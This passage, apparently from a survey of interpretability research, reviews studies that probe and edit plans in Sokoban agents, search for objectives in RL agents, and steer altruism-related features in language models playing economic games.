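Trim and Grayston also examined the network's internal activity and, in the layers they inspected, found no channel that responded only to the cheese. This is compatible with the 11 cheese-tracking channels, since a channel can track the cheese and also respond to other things. The swaps between mazes with cheese in the same place suggest that these 11 channels do both.

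### Probing and editing plans in Sokoban

In the puzzle game Sokoban, an agent pushes four boxes onto four targets in a small walled grid. It cannot pull boxes, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) looked for plans in a Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC), a type of network that carries activity over from one moment to the next. This one processed each position three times before moving. Its designers gave it no model of the game and no search procedure.

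Bush and colleagues trained two linear probes to make predictions about every square of the grid. One predicted whether the agent would step onto the square later, and from which direction. The other predicted whether the agent would push a box off the square, and in which direction. Each probe used only the 32 activations for that square in one layer, yet both were far more accurate than probes trained on the raw observation.

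When the probes' predictions were drawn as arrows on the board, they usually formed connected paths from boxes to targets. At the start of a level, several paths grew at once, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. Some changed course when they turned out to be blocked. When Bush and colleagues made the agent wait for five steps before its first move, the predictions became more accurate, as expected if the network was still improving its plan. During training, agents began to benefit from these pauses at about the time the probes became accurate.

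To test whether the agent follows these plans, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route and a long one. In 200 levels the routes were for the agent itself, and in another 200 they were for a box. The agent normally took the short route. They added the probe's direction for "never" on the squares of that route, and its direction for moving onto the long route on one square. An edit counted as a success only if the agent then solved the level by the long route. As a control, they used random directions of similar size.

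| Layer edited | Agent's route, trained probes | Agent's route, random directions | Box's route, trained probes | Box's route, random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Random directions sometimes diverted the agent too, though less often than the probes' directions did. The random directions' success rates had standard deviations of up to 38 percentage points, so some must have worked much better than others. The result is clearest for the box's route in the third layer, where random edits almost never succeeded.

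Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, tested similar probes on difficult standard levels. Their probe for box movements predicted at least 90% of the moves the agent made 50 steps later. They also trained probes to predict which box the agent would move next and which target it would fill next. The table gives each probe's F1 and how often an edit changed the agent's behaviour as intended. In the last column, a case counts as a success if any of the alternatives they tried worked.

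| What the probe predicts | F1 | Edits that worked, average | Edits that worked, best case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directions of box movements | 86.4% | 49.3% | 82.5% |
| Directions of the agent's movements | 72.3% | 7.1% | 20.7% |
| Next box | 74.2% | 5.5% | 15.1% |
| Next target | 54.3% | 4.6% | 13.2% |

Edits to the agent's own path rarely worked for Taufeeque and colleagues, although Bush and colleagues had succeeded more than 90% of the time. Differences in the levels and the edits may explain this. Bush and colleagues tested short routes on which the agent pushed no boxes, and they edited the whole route at every step. Taufeeque and colleagues edited only the current square, and in their levels the agent was often busy with a box. An edit that changes only part of a plan can therefore fail even when the plan is genuine.

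### How the network builds its plans

In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) found that they could read the plans without probes. Of the network's 96 channels, 59 store future movements, and they called these path channels. For example, strong activity on a square in a "box right" channel means that the agent will push a box right from there. When they stopped the path channels from carrying over information from earlier steps, the share of levels solved fell by 57.6%. It fell by 10.5% when they did the same to the other 37 channels, and by 41.3% when they did it to 37 randomly chosen path channels.

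Editing the box channels changed the agent's next action in 86.3% of cases, slightly more than the best case for the earlier probe. Editing a group of channels that collect the next move just before the output changed the action in 99.7% of cases, but this result is less informative because these edits simply overwrite the agent's decision.

The network's weights show how it builds a path:

- Weights near the input start short paths beside the boxes and the targets.
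- Other weights extend each path by one square at a time, straight ahead if possible.
- Walls produce negative activity, which spreads back along a blocked path and erases it.
- If two paths would take a box in different directions from the same square, each suppresses the other until the stronger one wins.

To test the third step, the researchers made the activity at a wall positive, and the network planned a route straight through the wall. The network had trained only on 10×10 boards, and its paths faded out on much larger ones. The researchers tested the weights they believed extend paths by increasing them 20–40%, which let the network solve some larger levels, including one of 40×40. Four other networks, trained separately, had the same kinds of channels and weights.

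### The plan and the goal it serves

A plan is a sequence of future actions meant to achieve a goal. Closing a road changes a driver's route but not the destination, and the Sokoban edits similarly changed the agent's plan but not its goal. In the levels that Bush and colleagues built, a diverted agent still pushed every box onto a target. When Taufeeque and colleagues stopped editing in their 2024 study, the network usually replaced the imposed plan with a better one. Edits to a box's direction also tended to fail if they would have left the box stuck. So something the edits had not changed still directed the plan at the targets.

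The 2025 study found part of it. Eight channels mainly mark the targets, and paths start growing backwards from them. The counterpart of the cheese edit would be to mark an empty square as a target in these channels. If the network then planned a route to that square and pushed a box there, the channels would store a goal in the same sense as channel 55. The edits to the "next target" are a poor substitute because they concerned the order in which the agent fills the targets, not their locations, and used the least accurate of the four probes.

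The goal of putting boxes on targets is the same in every level, so training may have built it into the weights that start paths at targets. A search for activation features that vary between episodes would then miss this goal.

### Comparing weights after a change of reward

*Trying to isolate objectives*, an informal online report, describes an attempt to find an agent's objective in its weights. The author trained a small agent on one reward until it seemed to know its environment well, then trained it on a different reward in the same environment. If the agent already understood the environment, the second round of training should mainly have changed its objective, so the difference between the weights before and after that round should show where the objective was.

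The method failed. It assumes that the agent works out each action from its knowledge and its objective. If the weights contain the policy directly, training on B changes the policy as well as the objective, and the difference in weights combines both changes. Training may also change how the network represents its environment.

The author then tried to reverse the change. If M_A and M_B are the weights after the first and second rounds, the new weights were

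M_A − (M_B − M_A)

The author hoped this agent would try to get as little of B as possible. Because the subtraction also damaged the agent's skills, they retrained it briefly on A. The retrained agent showed no visible tendency to avoid B.

This attempt assumed that reversing a change in the weights reverses its effect, which need not be true in a neural network. Suppose the strength of an agent's attraction to an object is the product of two weights. Training on B raises both weights from 0.1 to 1, so the attraction rises from 0.01 to 1. Reversing the change means subtracting 0.9 from each original weight instead of adding it, which gives −0.8. The product of the two weights is then 0.64, so the agent is still attracted to the object.

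The author suggests training several copies of the agent on different second rewards and averaging the changes to cancel out the irrelevant ones. This might also cancel out the changes that encode the new objectives. The report gives no measurements, and its author came to think the experiments needed a clearer idea of what an objective is. The failure is evidence against this method of finding an objective, but not evidence that the agent had none.

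### One criterion or many drives

The author had been looking for a single objective that the agent uses to plan. One commenter on the report thought agents were unlikely to learn a single objective. In the commenter's view, training produces many simple tendencies, each active in certain situations, and small agents can manage with these alone. An explicit objective becomes useful only once a network searches among options. The author leaned slightly towards explicit objectives, arguing that planning probably involves evaluating outcomes by some measure, so an agent capable of long-term planning might have to store an objective.

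The maze network seems to support the first view. It has at least two destinations, and researchers can strengthen its attraction to one while weakening its attraction to the other. But during training the cheese was always near the corner, so going to either one earned much the same reward. Such training naturally produces two drives, which may be less common in agents rewarded for reaching only one of the destinations.

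Sokoban is a better test of whether planning needs an explicit criterion, because the network clearly plans. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues looked for values attached to competing plans and found none. A probe on a whole layer reproduced the critic's value estimate with an R² of at least 97.7%, but they suspected that it was counting the squares the agent would step on. The agent loses 0.1 points per step, so the length of the plan almost determines its value. They concluded, with low confidence, that the network does not search by comparing the values of several plans.

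By 2025, Taufeeque and colleagues had found competing paths in the same network and took a different view. They interpret the strength of a path as a learned value and describe the network as a *mesa-optimizer*, a trained system that pursues a goal through its own internal reasoning. But they found that this strength doesn't reflect the path's length. In one test, they gave the network two unfinished paths for a box, one 13 squares long when complete and the other 7. When each path had two squares left to fill in, the network chose the longer one. When the longer path had three squares left and the shorter one had two, it chose the shorter one. The network usually takes short routes only because they connect first.

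The strength of a path is therefore not its value in the sense of expected return. True values would fall by 0.1 for every extra step, so a probe trained for TD consistency would probably miss the quantity that decides between paths. Local competition between paths is usually enough for the network to choose, but it also leads to mistakes that a single overall criterion should prevent. In one level, for example, the agent keeps trying to push two boxes onto the same target.

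These results count against the claim that planning always needs one explicit criterion. But Sokoban requires little of such a criterion, because nothing happens by chance and all the targets are worth the same. A network that had to choose between gambles could not decide just by which path connects first.

Another commenter suggested training agents on tasks that require search and have objectives that can vary, such as chess with different rules. Researchers could copy a network's activity from a game played under one rule into a game played under another. This edit should change the network's objective in every position if it stores a single criterion, but only in some positions if it relies on many separate drives.

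## Agents with partly shared interests

The maze and Sokoban agents acted alone. When several agents share an environment, a researcher can again examine one situation from more than one agent's perspective, as in the two-player Pong study, but the agents' values need not sum to zero. In a mixed-motive setting, the agents' interests partly agree and partly conflict. The standard example is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. In the table, "half the difference" is the first player's payoff minus the second's, all divided by two.

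| First player | Second player | Payoffs | Sum | Half the difference | Half the sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperates | Cooperates | 3, 3 | 6 | 0 | 3 |
| Cooperates | Defects | 0, 5 | 5 | −2.5 | 2.5 |
| Defects | Cooperates | 5, 0 | 5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Defects | Defects | 1, 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 |

In a zero-sum game, the two players' payoffs add up to 0 in every outcome. Here the sums range from 2 to 6, so subtracting a constant cannot make one player's payoffs the negative of the other's. Measuring one player's payoffs in different units does not help either, because the two middle rows would then have different sums.

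A probe trained with the consistency term from Pong would have to rate mutual cooperation and mutual defection equally, although both players are better off when both cooperate. In each case, the situation looks the same from either side, so the probe gives the same output for both views. The term requires those outputs to sum to zero, so both must be zero. At best, the probe could find half the difference between the players' values, which measures how far ahead a player is, but it would miss half the sum, which measures how well the players are doing together.

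### Opposed, identical and mixed interests

In a constant-sum game, the payoffs always add up to the same number, so subtracting half that number from each player's value restores the sign change between them. If two players divide 10 points and expect 7 and 3, subtracting 5 from each leaves 2 and −2. With discounting, the amount to subtract depends on how much of the game is left. For example, with a discount factor of 0.9, the two values sum to 10 on the last step, 9 on the step before and 8.1 on the step before that. After this correction, a value representation still has to be distinguished from the same competing explanations as in Pong.

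In a common-payoff game, both players receive the same reward. Two cooks who share the credit for every soup have equal values, so the consistency term becomes

(f(s) − f(s′))²

Any feature of the shared situation also satisfies this relation, including the elapsed time, the number of soups delivered and the layout of the kitchen. Elapsed time would fail the test in Pong because it does not change sign, but it passes here. The relation does exclude features that differ between the two cooks' views, such as a cook's own position. The relation also depends on the cooks having the same information. If only one can see that a pot is empty, their value estimates should differ.

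In a mixed game, how the players' values relate depends on the situation and on how the players behave. Orner, Maksimov and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Decisions of Agents in Mixed-Motive Games*, measured this relation in Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players compete for control of Europe and often help one another. From a given position, they simulated the next turn many times, estimated how well each player was doing after each simulation, and calculated the correlation between the estimates for every pair of players. A strong positive correlation suggests shared interests, and a strong negative correlation suggests conflict.

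The same calculation for the prisoner's dilemma gives about −0.69 if both players choose at random, but 1 if they always make the same choice. The game's payoffs are the same in both cases, so a researcher cannot derive a fixed relation from the rules. Measuring the correlation requires a value estimate for every player, so it does not solve the problem of finding value without labels.

### Varying one player's payoff

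A researcher can instead change one player's payoff, hold the other's fixed, and observe how the agent responds. Let x be the agent's own payoff and y the other player's, and suppose the agent tries to maximise

U = x + wy

An agent with a weight w of 0 cares only about its own payoff, one with a weight of 1 cares about the total, and one with a weight of −1 cares about how far ahead it is. If both players have the same weight, their utilities sum to (1 + w)(x + y) and differ by (1 − w)(x − y). In every game, each utility is therefore the negative of the other when w is −1, and the two are equal when w is 1. Neither relation holds in general for other weights, so a researcher would need to know the weight before choosing which relation to search with.

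Choices can reveal the weight. *General Social Agents* (2025) describes an experiment by the economists Charness and Rabin in which person B chooses between two ways of paying B and a passive person A. One option gives B 600 and A 400, and the other gives B 300 and A 700. They are worth 600 + 400w and 300 + 700w to B, so B should take the second only if w is greater than 1. To find the weight more precisely, the researcher can keep B's amounts fixed and raise A's amount in the second option until B switches. If B switches when A would receive a, then

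w = 300/(a − 400)

A switch at 1,000 implies a weight of 0.5, and a switch at 1,900 implies 0.2. Andreoni and Miller used a similar method with people. They varied the cost of giving from 0.25 to 3 and fitted a utility function to the choices, as described in *From Outcome-Based to Language-Based Preferences* (2022). The function also fitted results from other experiments, including the prisoner's dilemma.

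The method could also help identify a feature inside a network. If a feature rises by 0.2 when the agent's own payoff rises by 1, and by 0.1 when the other's payoff rises by 1, the ratio gives a weight of 0.5 on the other's payoff. The ratio does not depend on the feature's scale, and for small changes it is the same for any smooth increasing function of the utility. The researcher therefore does not need to know whether the feature represents utility or its cube, which the sign change in Pong cannot show.

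But a network given the payoffs may represent their sum (a ratio of 1) or their difference (a ratio of −1), regardless of what the agent prefers. To represent the agent's values, a feature must therefore have a ratio that matches the weight implied by the agent's choices. Editing the feature should then change those choices by the amount the formula predicts.

The formula for utility may also be wrong. Under the formula, an agent splitting $100 with another should keep everything if its weight on the other's payoff is below 1 and give everything away if the weight is above 1. An agent that gives half must care about something else, such as equality.

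When both players act, a player's best choice also depends on what it expects its partner to do. In the prisoner's dilemma, a player that gives its partner's payoff a weight of 0.5 should defect if it expects the partner to cooperate, because defecting is worth 5 and cooperating 4.5. If it expects the partner to defect, it should cooperate, because cooperating is worth 2.5 and defecting 1.5. To infer the weight from such choices, the researcher has to know what the player expects.

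### Reading a partner's goal

In a small experiment, Calvin Cao (2026) looked for such an expectation inside a network. The blog post *Do Model-free RL Agents Represent Each Other's Intent?* describes a 9×7 gridworld in which two agents start at the bottom and walk through one of three corridors to goals at the top. Each agent knows its own goal but not its partner's, and both lose reward if they collide in a corridor. The network was a modified version of the DRC from earlier Sokoban research, so it could accumulate evidence about the partner over several steps.

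Cao trained a linear probe on one agent's activations to predict which corridor the partner was heading for. The probe's F1 was 0.344 at the start of an episode, about the same as guessing among three corridors, and 0.903 by step five. The agent's activations had therefore come to contain information about the partner's goal that was not available at the start.

This information could just be the partner's position. An agent that has watched its partner move left for several steps can record where the partner is without inferring the partner's intended destination. A probe trained on the raw observations would show how much of the 0.903 requires inference.

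Cao then added the probe's direction for a corridor to the agent's activations during an episode. This slightly shifted the probabilities of the agent's next action but did not change its longer course of action. Only the direction for the right-hand corridor had a larger effect than a random direction, and that effect was 1.35 times as large. Cao suggests that the policy reads the partner's goal from a different combination of activations than the one the probe found. The agent could also see its partner throughout, so later observations may have corrected the edit.

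Both agents also used the same network weights. Cao warns that the probe may be detecting an effect of the shared weights instead of something the agent inferred from watching its partner, and plans to train separate networks. The experiment is one researcher's first attempt, so it is weak evidence about multi-agent systems in general.

Cao had difficulty extending this work. When Cao trained two agents on Sokoban levels designed for one, one agent solved the puzzle while the other stood in a corner to avoid penalties for moving. Cao next tried pre-trained agents for Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game. Adding a direction for "dish" to one agent's activations lowered the team's score by 20 points. But the agent's network compressed the kitchen into 64 numbers with no spatial layout, so Cao could not determine what the edit had made the agent represent.

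### Interventions on built-in concepts

Earlier work avoided having to find the right direction by building the concepts into the network. In *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior*, Grupen (2023) trained *concept bottleneck policies*. These policies first estimate quantities chosen by the researcher, such as each agent's position and orientation, and then choose an action from those estimates alone. Grupen added a penalty for inaccurate estimates to the usual reinforcement learning loss. After training, he replaced individual estimates with fixed values and measured how much reward the agents lost.

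In a cooking game, this method distinguished teams that coordinated from teams that did not. In one team, one cook carried tomatoes to the pot while the other delivered the soup, and replacing their estimates about each other made the team's reward collapse. Another pair worked independently on opposite sides of the kitchen, and the same replacement did not lower their reward. Grupen also replaced each cook's estimates about itself. This did not change the team's reward if the cook had never moved during the episode.

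The agents that coordinated relied on surprisingly little information. Grupen replaced their estimates about the teammate one at a time, and only replacing the estimate of the teammate's orientation lowered the reward. The result was the same when the replacement values came from normal play, so the drop was not just a reaction to an unfamiliar input. Agents trained without orientation among their concepts relied instead on whether the teammate was carrying soup.

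Grupen's interventions in Clean Up, a mixed-motive game, revealed exploitation. Agents earn reward by harvesting fruit, but the fruit grows only if someone cleans a polluted river, and cleaning earns no direct reward. Grupen replaced each agent's estimates one by one and looked for replacements that had similar effects on all the agents' rewards. The rewards of Agents 1 and 2 changed together, which at first suggested they were coordinating.

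The detailed comparison pointed to Agent 4 instead. Agent 4 left its patch of fruit to clean the river, and Agent 1 used Agent 4's orientation and the location of the nearest pollution to judge when to run to that patch and eat. When Grupen disrupted either estimate, Agent 1 collided with Agent 2, which explained why the two agents' rewards changed together.

Agent 1 thus kept track of another agent without necessarily giving any weight to its payoff. An agent can use a representation of its partner to exploit the partner as well as to cooperate. To estimate how much weight Agent 1 gives to Agent 4's payoff, a researcher would have to change what Agent 4 stood to gain without changing what Agent 1 itself stood to gain. For example, the researcher could place fruit where only Agent 4 could reach it and see whether Agent 1 was more willing to help. These agents do not see payoffs as numbers,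 so the researcher has to vary them through the environment.

Grupen's method guarantees that actions depend on the concepts, but it can reveal only concepts the researcher built in. Research on ordinary multi-agent networks was still rare two years later. *Perspectives for Direct Interpretability in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Poupart, Beynier and Maudet, 2025) proposed editing activations to make agents more cooperative but did not test the idea.

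### Generous and selfish language models

Language models are easier to test in one respect, because researchers can state the payoffs in the prompt. Several studies use the dictator game, in which one player, the dictator, divides a sum of money and the recipient has to accept the result. The dictator therefore doesn't need to predict the recipient's response. In *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked Llama-3.1-8B to divide $100 and looked for the internal features that affected its choice.

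Two prompts differed in a single word, which described the model as either a "generous" or a "selfish" decision maker. The model gave away 49.1% on average with the generous prompt and 22.1% with the selfish one. With neither word it gave 46.4%, so "generous" changed little. People in dictator games give about 28% on average.

The researchers used sparse autoencoders to break the activations into features and selected the 2,048 that differed most consistently between the two prompts and eight reworded pairs. They then separated out 328 that were relatively more active on reasoning problems and 327 on tasks such as judging sentiment.

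To test whether the features affected giving, they kept the generous prompt but replaced selected features' activations with those from the selfish prompt.

| Features replaced | Fall in average giving, percentage points |
|---|---|
| More active on reasoning problems | 10.3 |
| More active on sentiment and similar tasks | 1.0 |
| Random selection from the remaining candidates | 0.6 |

The opposite swap raised giving under the selfish prompt. The features therefore affect the choice, but the test does not show that they store a weight on the recipient's payoff. The researchers selected them because they responded to the words "generous" and "selfish", so copying their activations from one run to the other may have much the same effect as changing the word in the prompt.

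Zhang and colleagues next combined the differences in the 655 classified features into one vector and added it to the activations under a neutral prompt. They also tried this in other games, including the trust game, where an investor chooses how much of $100 to send to another player, who receives three times that amount and may return some of it. The model normally sent 16.4%. Adding the vector raised this share to 43.2%, and subtracting the vector lowered it to 2.8%.

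A change this large in a different game shows that the vector does more than alter the answer to one prompt. But an investor may send more money because it cares about the other player or because it expects to get the money back. Even an investor with a weight of 0 should send everything if it expects the other player to return more than a third of what arrives.

As a placebo test, the researchers applied the vector to three arithmetic puzzles that also have whole-number answers. One asked for the price of a ball when a bat and ball cost $12 together and the bat costs $10 more. The answers hardly changed, so the vector does not just make the model give larger or smaller numbers. However, the model's answers may be harder to shift because each puzzle has a correct one. A stricter placebo would be a choice that has no correct answer and involves no other person, such as how much to save. Zhang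 and colleagues did steer choices about saving and risk, but they included these choices because the preferences behind them may be related to altruism.

### Concern for others or a fair split

The ultimatum game is a sharper test of what the vector represents. One player proposes how to divide $100, and both get nothing if the other rejects the proposal. Adding the vector raised the model's offers as proposer, as concern for the other player would. It also raised the minimum that the model would accept as responder. A responder that cared about the proposer's payoff should instead accept less, because a rejection leaves the proposer with nothing too. The vector seems to push the model towards an even split in either role.

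The features' effects on individual words support this interpretation. The researchers listed the words each feature made more likely and sorted them into categories. Features related to fairness raised the probability of words such as "split", "equal" and "50", while those related to self-interest raised the probability of "zero" and "minimal". Some of the features may act quite directly on the number the model is about to write.

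Varying the payoffs could distinguish these explanations. In some versions of the dictator game, the recipient received a quarter of each dollar the model gave up, and in others four times as much as the model gave up. A dictator who puts a fixed weight on the recipient's payoff should give at a multiplier of 0.25 only if that weight is above 4, and at a multiplier of 4 only if it is above 0.25. A dictator who wants equal payoffs should give $80 at the lower multiplier and $20 at the higher one. The vector increased giving at both multipliers, and a rise in a single weight would explain this only if the weight became very large. Comparing the amounts given at different multipliers would reveal more about the preference than knowing only that giving increased.

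Sun and Zhang (2026), in *Persona Vectors in Games*, obtained an altruism vector without a game. They had Qwen 2.5-7B respond to 50 moral dilemmas, with some prompts encouraging altruism and others self-interest, and averaged the difference in activations. In the dictator game, the model normally gave $15. With three times the vector added, it gave as much as $55, slightly more than an even split.

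Subtracting the vector had weaker effects, and subtracting more than twice the vector made the model give more in the dictator and ultimatum games. If the vector changed a single weight, subtracting it should have made the model consistently less generous. Sun and Zhang suggest that altruism and selfishness may lie along different directions.

The vector also changed how the model talked. In the dictator game, the model used the word "utility" 1.5 times per response when the researchers subtracted three times the vector, compared with 0.02 times when they added the same amount. Words and choices did not always change together. In a game where the model could compensate someone it had harmed, strong steering tripled the altruism ratings another model gave it but raised its payment by only half. A similar vector for forgiveness made the model sound more forgiving in a trust game but send less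 money to a player who had betrayed it. A study that judged altruism by the model's explanations alone would therefore have overestimated the effect.

Sun and Zhang built another vector for whether the model expected other players to be altruistic. This vector changed the model's predictions about others more than the original altruism vector did. Because the two vectors' effects are partly separate, they could help with the trust game, where a change in either expectations or concern for the other player can increase investment.

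### A stored weight or a persona

These results could mean that the model stores a weight on other people's payoffs, or that it can play a generous or selfish character when something in its prompt or activations triggers this. Both could be true, since adopting a character might set the weight that the model then uses in its choices. But if the model uses such a weight, its choices should stay consistent with that weight as the payoffs, wording and game change.

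Einwiller, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues note in *Benevolent Dictators?* (2025) that small changes to a prompt can significantly affect a model's decisions. *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents* (2023) shows that models can also adopt a preference stated in the prompt. In versions of Charness and Rabin's games, models told to be selfish generally chose the most for themselves, those told to value efficiency chose the largest total, and those told to dislike inequality chose the smallest gap between players.

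In *IDEEA*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) compared prompting with steering while varying the payoffs. They asked Llama 3 8B to make 240 choices between two divisions of money, repeated each choice five times, and estimated how strongly the answers reflected each of four traits. Their steering method uses the model's current activations to select from several directions for a trait. The table shows the estimates for one version of this method.

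| Condition | Competitiveness | Dislike of inequality | Self-interest | Concern for total welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering or persona | 0.256 | 0.085 | 0.557 | 0.086 |
| Prompt names the persona | 0.578 | 0.522 | 0.547 | 0.468 |
| Prompt also explains how it decides | 0.674 | 0.798 | 0.680 | 0.781 |
| Steering | 0.445 | 0.561 | 0.657 | 0.527 |

On average, steering had about the same effect as naming the persona and a smaller one than explaining how the persona decides. This would make sense if steering mainly invokes a persona. It does not rule out that steering acts on a weight, because the fitted traits describe the model's choices, not what steering changed inside it.

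Researchers do not agree on which behaviour counts as altruistic. Fan, Murugan and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting and Steering LLM Agents for Social Simulations*, trained a probe by labelling accepted offers in the ultimatum game as high altruism and rejected offers as low altruism. The vector from Zhang and colleagues made the model demand more before accepting, so by this labelling it would make a responder less altruistic. Acceptance is also a poor label for altruism because a selfish responder should accept any positive offer. Fan and colleagues found that changing the worked examples in the prompt was enough to move the responder's acceptance threshold from about 10 to 40 tokens, the game's currency.

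The best evidence for a consistent preference comes from behaviour. In *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026) had three language models play games about public goods, shared risks and a resource that could run out. They varied the payoffs and told each model exactly how its partner would act. Their utility function gave separate weights to the model's own payoff, the partner's payoff, inequality and an environmental outcome. They also allowed for short-sighted planning, a habit of repeating actions and random mistakes, to avoid counting these as preferences.

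A model fitted to choices in one game helped to predict choices in the others, which is consistent with some preference carrying over. The persona in the prompt broadly changed the fitted weights as intended, although how closely the weights matched the persona varied between language models and games. Preferences estimated from 15 simpler choice tasks, some similar to dictator games, did not consistently predict choices in the games. A feature that controls giving in a dictator game may therefore reveal little about how a language model acts when several aims conflict.

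Abels and colleagues did not examine activations, and the steering studies did not show that their features contained a weight. The internal evidence so far fits a promptable persona at least as well as a stored weight. Researchers could combine the methods by estimating the weight from choices under a neutral prompt, steering a feature, and estimating the weight again with new payoffs. If the feature controls a weight, a single new value of that weight should explain the steered choices at every multiplier and in both roles of the ultimatum game.

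For a clearer test, researchers could train several copies of a network on the reward x + wy, where x and y are the two payoffs and the weight w differs between copies. They could then give the copies identical situations and look for a feature whose response to x and y matches the weight used in training. Editing that feature in one copy should make it choose like a copy trained with another weight. This test would not need a persona prompt, and the researchers would know each copy's weight in advance.
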